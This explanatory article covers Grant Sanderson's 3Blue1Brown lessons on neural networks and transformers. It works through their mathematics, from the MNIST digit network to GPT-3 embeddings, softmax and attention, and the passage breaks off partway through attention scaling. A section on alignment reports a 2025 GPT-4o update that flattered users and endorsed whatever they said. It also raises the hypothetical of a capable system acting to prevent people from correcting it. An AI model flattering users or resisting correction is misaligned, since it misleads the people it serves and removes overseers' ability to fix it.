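# 3Blue1Brown's neural network and transformer series, and what it says about AI risk

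## The channel, the series and the question of risk

3Blue1Brown is a YouTube channel on which Grant Sanderson, an American mathematics educator, explains mathematics with animations. Between October 2017 and November 2026 he published eleven lessons there on neural networks, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and most other current AI, and on the ideas they rest on. The lessons are among the most widely seen technical explanations of AI. They start with a small network that recognises handwritten digits, then move on to the transformer, the design that today's language models use, and then to the link between predicting text and compressing it.

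The lessons are almost entirely about what a neural network computes and how training sets the numbers it computes with. They include very little about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, or about AI risk, which here means the danger of serious harm from advanced AI, especially from systems that are misaligned or beyond human control.

### Sanderson and the channel

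The channel began as a way for Sanderson to practice programming while he finished a mathematics degree at Stanford University, where he also studied computer science. He wrote a graphics library in Python and gave himself the goal of making a video with it. He published the first one on 4 March 2015. The library grew into manim, short for Mathematical Animation Engine, which is free for anyone to use. Users write code that describes a grid, an arrow or an equation and how it should move, and manim turns the code into video clips. Sanderson uses it for almost all the animation on the channel. In *About*, he calls his own version a testing ground and sends newcomers to a more stable one that volunteers maintain.

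After Stanford, Sanderson joined Khan Academy, a non-profit that publishes free lessons online. According to an interview on Dropbox's blog, he was hired through its talent search and worked on articles and videos about multivariable calculus while he got the channel going. 3Blue1Brown has been his main work since the end of 2016. He has a small team, and viewers rather than sponsors fund the channel. The first neural network lessons therefore date from his first year of working mainly on 3Blue1Brown.

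The channel has two kinds of lesson. In *About the Channel*, Sanderson groups neural networks with linear algebra, calculus and quantum computing as standard topics that people may be searching for, where the aim is to motivate mathematics by its usefulness. The other lessons are puzzles, in which he treats mathematics more as an art. Both kinds are about mathematics, which affects what anyone can fairly expect of his lessons on AI.

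Sanderson advises other people who make such videos to give examples before general frameworks and never to start with definitions. Chapter 1 of the series, *But what is a neural network?*, accordingly opens on a sloppily written 3. Within the first two minutes, he tells viewers that he hardly needs to argue for the importance of neural networks and turns to their structure, saying he wants to show what one is, "not as a buzzword but as a piece of math".

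### The audience

The channel grew quickly after the transformer lessons came out. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes a widely read blog, reported over 6 million subscribers in April 2024 and called the new lesson on attention "by far the clearest explanation I've seen of the topic anywhere" (Willison, 2024, *3Blue1Brown*). By June 2025 vidIQ, a company that sells YouTube statistics, counted 7.38 million subscribers and about 660 million views. In autumn 2026 the channel had 8.81 million subscribers and 806 million views.

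Chapter 1 is the most watched of the AI lessons with available figures, with about 22.5 million views by spring 2026, though it has also been out the longest. For the later lessons, Awesome Papers' *Top videos*, a ranking of popular videos about language models, lists 11 million views for chapter 5, 7.1 million for the short introduction of 2024 and 4.4 million for chapter 6, as of August 2026 or shortly after. Chapter 5 ranks first on that list, and a three-and-a-half-hour lecture by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, is second with 8.4 million.

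Together these four lessons have about 45 million views, between 5 and 6 per cent of the channel's total. One person can account for several views, and a view doesn't show that anyone followed the argument to the end. Chapter 6 appeared six days after chapter 5 but has 40 per cent of its views, so many people seem to have watched the overview of the transformer and skipped the explanation of its central operation. The counts may also understate the audience, because YouTube is not available in China and volunteers post the lessons with Chinese translations on Bilibili, a Chinese video site.

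### The lessons in order

The dates up to 2024 come from *Neural Networks*, the page on 3Blue1Brown's website that collects the lessons. The chapter numbers are from YouTube.

| Date | Lesson | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 5 October 2017 | Chapter 1, *But what is a neural network?* | The structure of a network that recognises digits |
| 16 October 2017 | Chapter 2, *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn* | Training as the gradual reduction of error |
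| 3 November 2017 | Chapter 3, *What is backpropagation really doing?* | The algorithm behind training, in pictures |
| 3 November 2017 | Chapter 4, *Backpropagation calculus* | The same algorithm, in formulas |
| 1 April 2024 | Chapter 5, *But what is a GPT?* (later *Transformers, the tech behind LLMs*) | The overall structure of a transformer; words as lists of numbers |
| 7 April 2024 | Chapter 6, *Visualizing Attention, a Transformer's Heart* (later *Attention in transformers, step-by-step*) | How words in a passage affect one another |
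| 31 August 2024 | Chapter 7, *How might LLMs store facts* | Where a model may keep what it has learned |
| 20 November 2024 | *Large Language Models explained briefly* | An eight-minute introduction for newcomers |
| 7 June 2026 | *Reinventing Entropy* | Compression, part 1 |
| 16 July 2026 | *But what is Cross-Entropy?* | Compression, part 2 |
| November 2026 | Third compression video | Compression, part 3 |

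On the website, chapter 3 is a written extra, *Analyzing our neural network*, and the two lessons on backpropagation are chapters 4 and 5. A reader who follows the site will find two different chapters numbered 5.

Nearly six and a half years separate chapter 4 from chapter 5. When Sanderson made the first four chapters, researchers at Google had only just introduced the transformer, and ChatGPT was five years away. It is not surprising that a 2017 lesson on reading digits doesn't mention the dangers of AI. The omission would be more surprising in the lessons of 2024 and 2026, which are about the systems that people were worried about by then.

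In April 2026 Sanderson meant the compression videos to be a single lesson on cross-entropy, the measure of prediction error that language models reduce in the first stage of their training. Two months later he had plans for three, as he explains in the newsletter post that announced the first, although cross-entropy "amounts to just one line of code" in a training program. He was drawn in by the slogan "compression is intelligence" and had long wanted to cover information theory, the mathematics of storing and sending messages. *Reinventing Entropy* (Sanderson, 2026) starts from the question of how far language can be compressed. *But what is Cross-Entropy?* (Sanderson, 2026) covers how much space compressed data takes up when the compression relies on a wrong model of the probabilities.

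Two other items are related to the series but not part of it. One is a 37-minute guest video from July 2025 by Welch Labs, another educational channel, on how AI produces images and video. It has about 2 million views. The other is Sanderson (2024), *Visualizing transformers and attention*, a talk he gave at an event held by the technology company TNG. He published it on the same day as the short introduction, which he made for a museum exhibit. The introduction was the last of the 2024 lessons, but the website places it before chapter 5 as the starting point for beginners.

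### Networks, vectors and training

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns input numbers into output numbers. For a picture, the inputs might be the brightness of each pixel. In a language model, they stand for words or pieces of words. Between input and output are layers of neurons, a term borrowed from the brain that overstates the similarity. In chapter 1 of the 3Blue1Brown series, Sanderson asks viewers to think of a neuron as "a thing that holds a number". The computer calculates that number by multiplying each number in the previous layer by a weight, adding the results and one further adjustable number, and usually putting the sum through a simple function. The weights and the other adjustable numbers are the network's parameters.

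A vector is a list of numbers in a fixed order, such as (3, 1). With only two entries it is easy to draw as an arrow, three steps to the right and one step up. The vectors inside a large language model have thousands of entries, and nobody can picture an arrow in that many dimensions, but the arithmetic stays the same. The operation that matters most in the series is the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the products:

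$$\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b} = a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 + \dots + a_nb_n$$

The dot product of (3, 1) and (2, 1) is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7, and the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. The vectors (3, 1) and (−1, 3) are at a right angle, and their dot product is −3 + 3 = 0. The vectors (3, 1) and (−2, −1) point in nearly opposite directions, and their dot product is −7. The sign therefore shows whether two vectors point in broadly the same direction. The size also depends on their lengths, so a large dot product doesn't necessarily mean that their directions are close. The weighted sum inside a neuron is the dot product of the incoming numbers and the weights. A transformer also uses dot products to calculate which words in a passage are relevant to which others.

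Training sets the parameters. They begin as random numbers, so an untrained language model produces gibberish. In each training step, according to *Large Language Models explained briefly* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024), the computer feeds the model a piece of text without its last word and compares the model's prediction with the actual word. It then shifts all the parameters slightly to make the actual word a little more probable and every other word a little less. After an enormous number of these steps, the predictions become reasonable even for text that was not in the training data.

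Engineers choose a model's design, training text and measure of error, but training sets the parameters, of which large models have hundreds of billions. The model's behaviour comes out of this tuning, which Sanderson and Sun say makes it "incredibly challenging" to understand why a model makes the exact predictions it does. They also point out that completing a random passage from the internet is a very different goal from being a good assistant. Chatbots therefore go through a later stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which workers flag unhelpful or problematic output and their corrections adjust the parameters to favour answers that people prefer.

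### What alignment and AI risk mean

The answers people prefer are not always the ones they ought to get. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed whatever they told it. By OpenAI's account, part of the cause was a change in training that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. People often approve of answers that agree with them, so the training made such answers more likely, even though OpenAI did not want a model that flattered users. This was a mild failure of alignment, and the company could undo it. The worry about AI risk is that a similar gap between what training rewards and what developers want could open in a far more capable system doing long, important work that people cannot easily check, and that such a system might act to prevent people from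 correcting it. Researchers disagree widely about how likely that is.

A lesson on this could fit naturally on a mathematics channel. Sanderson could show how thousands of human judgements become a single score, and how a model can raise that score in ways none of the judges foresaw. He would need little beyond the tools of chapter 2.

It would be just as natural to leave AI risk out. A lesson on how an engine burns fuel need not deal with road accidents, and a viewer who comes for the mathematics of attention has no obvious claim to a lecture on the future of humanity. But engineers can explain why an engine does what it does, whereas the training method Sanderson explains is a large part of the reason nobody can tell a model's aims from its design. One could conclude that mechanism and danger belong in the same lesson, or that a viewer who has understood the mechanism already has the harder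 half of the argument for concern and can find the rest elsewhere. Which conclusion fits the series depends on what its viewers learn from it and why Sanderson chose to cover what he did.

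## The 2017 chapters: a network that reads handwritten digits

The four chapters of 2017 all use one example, a network that identifies the handwritten digit in a small picture. People do this easily, but almost nobody could write rules that would let a computer do it. The pictures come from MNIST, a free collection of tens of thousands of handwritten digits, each labeled with the correct digit. Recognizing them is the usual first example in the field, and the network is small enough for viewers to follow every step and train it on their own computers.

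### From pixels to a digit

Each picture is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, so the network has 784 inputs, each a number from 0 for black to 1 for white. It has ten output neurons, one per digit, and its answer is the digit whose neuron has the highest number. Between the inputs and outputs, Sanderson puts two hidden layers of 16 neurons each. In the written version of chapter 1 on 3Blue1Brown's website, he acknowledges that these choices are arbitrary, explaining that two layers suited the way he wanted to motivate the structure and that 16 neurons fitted on the screen.

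Each neuron after the input layer has one weight for every neuron in the previous layer and one bias, a number it adds to its weighted sum.

| Connections | Weights | Biases |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels to first hidden layer | 784 × 16 = 12,544 | 16 |
| First to second hidden layer | 16 × 16 = 256 | 16 |
| Second hidden layer to outputs | 16 × 10 = 160 | 10 |
| Total | 12,960 | 42 |

That makes 13,002 parameters, and the great majority of them are weights on raw pixels. The calculation for a whole layer fits in one line:

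$$\mathbf{a}^{(1)} = \sigma\left(W\mathbf{a}^{(0)} + \mathbf{b}\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{a}^{(0)}$ is the list of 784 pixel values, $W$ is a grid of weights with 16 rows and 784 columns, $\mathbf{b}$ is the list of 16 biases, and $\mathbf{a}^{(1)}$ is the list of numbers in the first hidden layer. Each row of $W$ holds one neuron's weights, so multiplying $W$ by $\mathbf{a}^{(0)}$ gives all 16 dot products at once. The later layers use the same formula with their own weights and biases.

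The weights determine which pattern of pixels a neuron responds to. To show this, Sanderson arranges one neuron's 784 weights as a picture. If the weights are positive along a short strip, negative just around it and zero elsewhere, the weighted sum is largest when the image has a bright edge there. The bias sets how large the sum must be for the neuron to turn on. With a bias of −10, the neuron stays mostly off until the sum passes 10. The squashing function, called the sigmoid, is $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Without a nonlinear function like this, all the layers together would amount to a single linear step, and the network could do far less.

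By 2017, most people had already moved from the sigmoid to ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones alone. Lisha Li, who did her PhD on the theory of deep learning and represented the video's sponsor, the investment firm Amplify Partners, explains why at the end of chapter 1. The sigmoid is almost flat for large positive and negative sums, so small changes to the weights there have hardly any effect and training is slow. The written lesson slightly overstates ReLU's advantage by adding that changes to the weights then always give useful feedback, because ReLU is completely flat for negative sums.

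Sanderson also explains why layers might help. A 9 is a loop above a line, and a loop is made up of several short edges. The first hidden layer may detect edges, the second may combine them into loops and lines, and the output layer may combine those into digits. He calls this a hope and promises to check it after training.

### Training as a walk downhill

Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is. For a picture of a 3, the ideal output is 1 for the "3" neuron and 0 for the other nine. The cost of one picture is the sum of the squared differences from that ideal. If the network gives 0.5 for "3", 0.4 for "8" and 0 for everything else, the cost is 0.5² + 0.4² = 0.41. The cost of the whole network is the average over all the training pictures. (Language models use a different measure, cross-entropy.)

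With the training pictures fixed, this average depends only on the 13,002 parameters, and the task is to find values that make it small. No formula gives the lowest point directly. In 3Blue1Brown's *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn*, Sanderson starts with a function of one variable and compares the method to a ball rolling down a hill: start somewhere random, find the slope, move a little way down and repeat. With many parameters, the gradient takes the place of the slope. It is a list with one entry per parameter, and it points in the direction in which the cost rises fastest, so each step goes the opposite way:

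$$\mathbf{w} \leftarrow \mathbf{w} - \eta\nabla C$$

Here $\mathbf{w}$ is the list of all the weights and biases, $\nabla C$ is the gradient of the cost, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. A high learning rate lowers the cost faster but may overshoot the minimum. The descent ends in a local minimum. Which one it reaches depends on the random starting point, and it may not be the lowest.

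Sanderson remarks that, seen this way, learning is more like a calculus exercise than science fiction. "Learning" here means only changing the parameters to lower the cost on the training pictures. The cost function has no term for edges or loops, so gradient descent does not favor the weights Sanderson hoped for over others that give equally good answers.

### Backpropagation, with numbers

Backpropagation is the algorithm that computes the gradient. *What is backpropagation really doing?* (Sanderson and Pullen, 2017), a text Josh Pullen adapted from the video, begins with a picture of a 2 for which the untrained network's "2" neuron outputs only 0.2. Three things would raise that number: a higher bias, higher weights on the connections from active neurons, or different activations in the layer before. Training can't set those activations directly, but it can change the weights and biases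 that produce them. The other nine outputs should go down, which would take different changes to the same earlier layer. The algorithm adds up all the desired changes, then repeats the process for the layer before that. It also averages over many pictures, because a network trained only on this one would end up classifying every picture as a 2.

The calculus chapter makes this exact for the simplest possible case, a chain with one neuron per layer. Sanderson and Pullen (2017), in *Backpropagation calculus*, write $a^{(L)}$ for the number in the last neuron, $a^{(L-1)}$ for the one before it and $y$ for the correct answer. The superscripts are labels, not powers. Then

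$$z = w\,a^{(L-1)} + b, \qquad a^{(L)} = \sigma(z), \qquad C = \left(a^{(L)} - y\right)^2$$

A small change in the weight $w$ changes $z$, which changes $a^{(L)}$, which changes the cost. The chain rule multiplies the three effects:

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial z}{\partial w}\cdot\frac{\partial a^{(L)}}{\partial z}\cdot\frac{\partial C}{\partial a^{(L)}} = a^{(L-1)}\cdot\sigma'(z)\cdot 2\left(a^{(L)}-y\right)$$

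The lesson leaves this in symbols, but small numbers make it easier to follow. Let $a^{(L-1)} = 0.5$, $w = 2$, $b = -1$ and $y = 1$. Then $z = 0$, the output is $\sigma(0) = 0.5$ and the cost is 0.25. The slope of the sigmoid at 0 is 0.25, so

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial w} = 0.5 \times 0.25 \times (-1) = -0.125$$

Raising the weight by 0.01 should therefore lower the cost by about 0.00125, and the cost does fall to 0.24875. For the bias, the first factor is 1 instead of 0.5, so the derivative is −0.25. One step with a learning rate of 1 moves the weight to 2.125 and the bias to −0.75. The output rises to about 0.58 and the cost drops to about 0.18.

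One layer further back, the weight replaces the first factor, so the cost changes by 2 × 0.25 × (−1) = −0.5 per unit of $a^{(L-1)}$. If the earlier neuron also has a weighted sum of 0 and receives 0.8 from the neuron before it, the derivative for its weight is 0.8 × 0.25 × (−0.5) = −0.1. The derivatives for both weights use the product 0.25 × (−1) from the last layer, and this reuse makes backpropagation fast. A single backward pass gives all 13,002 derivatives, whereas testing each parameter separately would take 13,002 extra runs of the network. With several neurons per layer, an early neuron affects the cost along several paths, and the algorithm adds up their contributions.

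In practice, the computer shuffles the pictures, splits them into batches of, say, 100, and takes a step after each batch rather than after going through all of them. Sanderson compares the result to a drunk man stumbling quickly down a hill.

### Inside the trained network

After training, the network gets about 96 per cent of new pictures right, and some changes to the hidden layers raise that to 98 per cent. More modern designs reach 99.75 per cent. Sanderson finds 96 per cent impressive for a program that nobody told what to look for. In 3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network*, he then looks for the edge detectors and doesn't find them. The weights of the first hidden layer, drawn as pictures, look almost random, with some loose blobs in the middle.

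Next he feeds the network an image of random noise. Its ten outputs don't have to sum to a fixed total, so it could give every digit a low score. Instead it classifies the noise as a 5, as confidently as it would a real 5. Sanderson says the network can recognise digits but "has no idea how to draw them". He blames the narrow training, in which every image was a clear digit in the centre of the grid and the cost function never rewarded uncertain outputs.

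Another reason the edges failed to appear, which Sanderson mentions only in passing, is that nothing in the training uses which pixels are next to each other. If the 784 pixels of every picture were scrambled in the same way, this network would learn just as well, although no person could read the digits. An edge, which is a natural unit for human eyes, is only one of very many combinations of inputs for this network.

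This is the first time the series shows that good performance doesn't reveal what a network has learned, a point that also applies to much larger models. A network with neat edge detectors might also have scored 96 per cent, so someone who knew only the score could have kept believing the story about edges and loops. The test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures, so the score didn't show how the network would respond to noise. The demonstration uses only one noise image and one small network, whose design Sanderson calls old technology from the 1980s and 1990s, and he draws no conclusion about danger from it. But it needs no statistics, and viewers can repeat it by scribbling in the drawing demo on the website.

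### Networks that memorise

The video of 3Blue1Brown's *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn* (2017) ends with a short conversation with Li that the written lesson leaves out. It addresses a harder version of the same problem, which is whether a low cost means that a network has found structure in the images or whether it could have memorised the answers. Li discusses three papers, which are linked in the video's description.

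Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced the correct labels of training images with random ones, so that a picture of a cat might count as a truck. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and ImageNet, with about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes. These are their results for Inception networks without the usual measures against overfitting:

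| Training data | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, true labels | 100% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR-10, random labels | 100% | 9.78% |
| ImageNet, true labels | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet, random labels | 95.20% | 0.11% |

The networks trained on random labels could do no better than guessing on new images, but they fitted the training images surprisingly easily. Zhang and colleagues kept the same training settings, and training took longer only by a small constant factor. They also proved that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights can represent any labelling of $n$ examples with $d$ inputs each. For CIFAR-10 that is a little over 100,000 weights, and their smaller Inception network had 1.6 million parameters. The digit network has only 13,002 parameters for tens of thousands of pictures, so it has much less capacity to memorise them.

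So we can use accuracy on new images, but not on the training images, to tell whether a network has found a pattern or stored the answers. That accuracy still doesn't show which pattern the network found, as the digit network's blobs demonstrate.

Li then turns to a reply from the following year, *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017), which accepted that networks can memorise noise but argued that they don't treat real data that way. When only some of the labels were random, accuracy on new images peaked before the network had fitted the training set. The network learned simple patterns first and memorised the exceptions later, which made it less accurate on new images. Another test used a network with two layers of 16 units, the same hidden layers as Sanderson's, on 1,000 shrunken MNIST digits. Only some of the real digits had a large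 influence on training, whereas nearly all the examples did when the data was random, as one would expect if the network had to store each one separately.

The third paper, *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues, 2014), compared a network's cost to the energy of a spin glass, a physics model of a disordered magnet. It argued that nearly all the valleys that training finds in a large network are about equally good. The researchers trained 1,000 networks with a single hidden layer of 25 to 500 neurons on reduced MNIST images and saw poor valleys mainly in the small networks. Li takes this to suggest that good solutions should be easier to find when the data has structure. That goes beyond the paper, whose theory treats the inputs as independent random numbers and so makes no distinction between structured data and noise. The researchers also said that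 some of their assumptions might be unrealistic. *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (Baskerville, Keating and colleagues, 2020) extended the analysis beyond ReLU and reported weaknesses as well as strengths in the spin-glass approach.

### What has become clearer since 2017

Networks' ability to memorise was at its most puzzling at the time of the conversation with Li, but it now looks much less mysterious. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that a model can be flexible enough to fit anything and still generalise, provided it is biased towards simple solutions. He gets the same behaviour from a degree-150 polynomial with a penalty that increases for higher powers. It fits simple data with a simple curve, but can also fit pure noise perfectly.

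Wilson also points to a kind of guarantee that is decades old. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{error on new data} \le \text{error on training data} + \sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest description of the trained network. The number of parameters doesn't appear. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels from ten classes can't have a description much shorter than the labels themselves, about 166,000 bits. The square root then exceeds 1, and since no error rate can be higher than 1, the guarantee is empty. If a network that fits the true labels compresses to 10,000 bits, its error on new images is at most about 26 percentage points above its training error. The same design can therefore do both things, and what matters is how simple the solution is. Why training so often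 arrives at a simple one is a further question, and a short description needn't be one that a person can read.

Memorising can also involve more than storing a label for each image. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained networks first on random labels and then on fresh images. The first round sometimes helped with the second, because the networks had learned something about the images themselves, and sometimes hurt it, because their later layers had become too specialised.

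Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks from different random starts on the same CIFAR-10 images with the same random labels. The networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training images, but on new images they increasingly disagreed as training went on, while each grew more confident. Networks trained on the true labels largely agreed on both. Attri and Guth also found that networks needed fewer passes through larger training sets, even with random labels. Arpit and colleagues had found the opposite for noise in a different kind of network, and nobody has yet explained how training on some examples can help a network memorise unrelated ones.

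## Chapters 5 and 6: how embeddings and attention are shown

The 2017 digit network has 13,002 parameters. For the 2024 transformer lessons, Sanderson moved to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion, and set out to show where all of them are. OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in May 2020, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives its main dimensions, including 96 layers and vectors of 12,288 numbers. The model was already old when chapter 5 came out. Sanderson says in the video that he used it because it was the first language model to catch the world's attention outside the field, and because companies have since become more secretive about such numbers (transcript in Curatube's *Transformers, the tech behind LLMs*).

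### A sentence on its way through GPT-3

Chapter 5, *Transformers, the tech behind LLMs* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024), splits the unfinished sentence "To date, the cleverest thinker of all time was" into twelve tokens. Most are whole words, but the comma is a separate token and "cleverest" becomes "cle", "ve" and "rest". GPT-3's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens: 256 for the possible values of a single byte, 50,000 for common combinations and one that marks the end of a text. Because any text can be represented as bytes, the model can process strings that nobody has written before. In a Hacker News thread about chapter 6, headed by Xcelerate, one commenter gave a language model a sum about having one "kjsdhlisrnj" and adding another, and it correctly answered two.

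The model then looks up the embedding of each token. This turns the sentence into a grid of 12 columns, each a vector of 12,288 numbers, for a total of 147,456 numbers. The grid passes through 96 layers. In each layer, an attention block updates each vector with information from the vectors before it, and then an MLP block, the subject of chapter 7, processes each vector separately. Both blocks add their results to the vectors they receive, so the grid keeps the same shape throughout.

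The prediction uses only the last column, which started as the embedding of "was". A matrix turns its 12,288 numbers into 50,257 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on all thirteen tokens. Repeating this produces an answer of any length.

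Sanderson remarks in the video that generating text by repeatedly predicting and sampling the next token doesn't feel as though it should work. When he ran GPT-2 on his laptop, the story it produced made little sense. Its successor, GPT-3, is the same basic model but much bigger, and it wrote a sensible story about a pi creature, the channel's mascot, living in a land of mathematics. Always picking the most probable token would be simpler than drawing one at random, but Sanderson and Sun explain in the short introduction that the text looks more natural if it sometimes includes less likely words. The random draw is why a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, although the model's calculation involves no chance.

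In chapter 6, Sanderson imagines giving the model most of a murder mystery, up to the words "Therefore the murderer was". The model predicts the name from a single vector, which began as the embedding of "was" and must by then contain everything in the book that bears on the name. Several people in the Hacker News thread asked how one list of numbers could hold a whole novel. The final vector needs only what matters for the next token, and the attention blocks let the last position draw repeatedly on earlier ones, which have their own partly processed information. A whole novel also wouldn't have fitted into GPT-3, which takes at most 2,048 tokens at a time, or roughly 1,500 English words.

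### Directions that carry meaning

The embeddings are the columns of a matrix with 12,288 rows and 50,257 columns, for a total of 617,558,016 parameters. The model looks up each embedding before using any context, so "mole" gets the same embedding whether the text is about animals, chemistry or skin.

Sanderson's main idea in this part of chapter 5 is that training tends to produce embeddings in which directions have meanings. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman", entry by entry, gives an arrow from one word to the other. The arrow from "king" to "queen" is similar, so one should be able to find the word for a female monarch by arithmetic:

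$$\mathbf{E}(\text{king}) + \mathbf{E}(\text{woman}) - \mathbf{E}(\text{man}) \approx \mathbf{E}(\text{queen})$$

Sanderson qualifies this with "at least, kind of". In the model he was using, "queen" was farther away than the arithmetic would lead you to expect, presumably because people don't use the word only for a female king. Words for family members worked better. In another example, Hitler plus Italy minus Germany lands very close to Mussolini.

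Even when the royal example works, it is little evidence that the step from "man" to "woman" led the search to "queen". The programming course Making With Code has students load a published set of word vectors with 100 numbers each. In that set, "queen" is already the nearest word to "king" before anyone adds or subtracts anything, with a similarity of 0.77 out of a possible 1. Programs that search for such analogies also usually exclude the input words from the results, because otherwise "king" itself would often come first.

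Sanderson's test of a plural direction is more convincing. He subtracts "cat" from "cats" and takes the dot product of the result with other nouns. The plurals consistently score higher than the singulars, though those nouns weren't used to define the direction. The words "one", "two", "three" and "four" also give increasing values.

None of these examples comes from GPT-3. The animations use a small model that only assigns vectors to words, and Sanderson says in the video that it isn't a transformer. The vectors in a real transformer can be less tidy. Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* lists the ten tokens that best match " her" in GPT-2. They are " her" itself, " hers", " herself" and seven variants of "her" and "she" that differ only in capitals or in whether a space comes first. Chapter 5 shows words for similar things gathering around "tower", so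 a viewer might not expect so many of the closest matches to be spelling variants.

The animations also show only three dimensions. Sanderson compares this to taking a flat slice through ordinary space and projecting every point onto it. The comparison is accurate, but a projection can lose almost all the information about where the points are. The vectors (1, 0, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 0, −5) are far apart, but they look identical if only the first three numbers are shown. A typical vector in GPT-3's space would shrink to about a sixty-fourth of its length if it were projected onto a random three-dimensional slice. A well-chosen slice can accurately show one relationship, such as the arrow from "man" to "woman", but the distances to other words shown there may mean very little.

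The three-dimensional picture also misrepresents angles. In three dimensions, only three directions can all be at right angles to one another, and two random vectors are usually well off perpendicular. In 12,288 dimensions, two random vectors are almost always close to perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.009, compared with 0.58 in three dimensions. Sanderson says in chapter 5 that having many distinct directions matters, but the picture can't show how many nearly perpendicular directions the space has room for. The argument about superposition in chapter 7 depends on there being room for many of them.

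### From scores to probabilities

The unembedding matrix, which produces the scores at the end, has one row of 12,288 numbers for each token. A token's score is the dot product of its row with the last vector. Sanderson counts another 617 million parameters for this matrix, which brings his running total to a little over 1.2 billion.

He probably counts the embedding matrix's parameters twice. Thomas (2025), who wrote a series of blog posts about building a language model from scratch, points out that GPT-2 reused its embedding matrix for the output. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), GPT-3 has the same architecture as GPT-2 except in its attention patterns. The total doesn't show whether GPT-3 also reused the matrix, because it rounds to 175 billion with or without a second one.

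The scores, which practitioners call logits, can be any numbers, positive or negative. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score, which makes them all positive, and divides each result by the sum so that they add up to 1. A further number $T$, the temperature, controls how strongly the highest scores dominate:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose there are only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At $T=1$ the powers of $e$ are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, their sum is 11.11, and the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At $T=0.5$ the scores double before the calculation, and the top token's probability rises to 0.87.

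| Temperature | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 1. The formula is undefined at 0, so programs pick the top token there. This is usually called greedy decoding, as it was in a talk at the 2025 AI Engineer World's Fair.

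Sanderson demonstrates the effect of temperature by having GPT-3 continue the words "once upon a time there was a". At temperature 0 it writes a trite version of Goldilocks. At a high temperature the story begins more originally, with a young web artist from South Korea, but soon turns into nonsense. He explains that he had to approximate the high temperature because OpenAI didn't allow values above 2. At each step he took the 20 most probable tokens, raised their probabilities to the power of 1/5 and sampled from them, which is equivalent to a temperature of 5 with every other token removed. Sampling from the whole vocabulary would have given a far worse result, because many of its 50,257 tokens are unlikely, and at temperature 5 a token with a probability of one in ten million still gets about a twentieth of the weight of a token with a probability of one half.

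### The fluffy blue creature

Sanderson covers softmax first because attention also uses it. In *Attention in transformers, step-by-step*, Sanderson and Sun (2024) explain a single attention operation, called a head, using the sentence "A fluffy blue creature roamed the verdant forest". They treat each word as one token and suppose that this head only adjusts nouns according to the adjectives in front of them. The head should change the vector for "creature" so that it represents a fluffy blue creature.

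The head multiplies each of the eight embeddings by a matrix, $W_Q$, to get a shorter vector of 128 numbers called a query. Sanderson describes the query of "creature" as a question about whether any adjectives come before it. A different matrix, $W_K$, turns each embedding into a key, also with 128 numbers, which he describes as a possible answer. If training had set the two matrices suitably, the keys of "fluffy" and "blue" would point in nearly the same direction as the query of "creature", and their dot products with it would be large. The dot product for the key of "the" would be small or negative.

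Purdue University's *Notebook 1* explains that if the head compared embeddings directly, the same vector would have to represent both the information relevant to a token and the information that token can provide to others. The scores would also be symmetrical, so "creature" would be exactly as relevant to "fluffy" as "fluffy" is to "creature". Using separate query and key matrices removes both constraints. Words would also tend to match themselves if embeddings were compared directly. In a worked example from Rose-Hulman, an engineering college, which uses the raw vectors, "The" scores 1.30 with itself, 1.08 with "cat" and 0.65 with "sat".

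Eight queries and eight keys give a grid of 64 dot products. The head turns this grid into weights in three steps.

It begins by dividing every score by the square root of the length of the keys, which for GPT-3 is $\sqrt{128}$, or about 11.3. Sanderson and Sun say only that this helps numerical stability. *A Practical Survey on Faster and Lighter Transformers* (2021) gives a fuller reason: dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores push softmax into a region where its gradients are tiny. If the 128 entries of a query and a key vary independently with a spread of about 1, their dot product has a spread of about 11.3. Two such scores typically differ by about 16, and softmax would give the higher one nearly nine million times the weight of the lower. After the division they differ by about 1.4, and the ratio is about 4. Training can still adjust a ratio of 4, but a ratio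 of nine million leaves it with tiny gradients, as the flat ends of the sigmoid did in the 2017 network.

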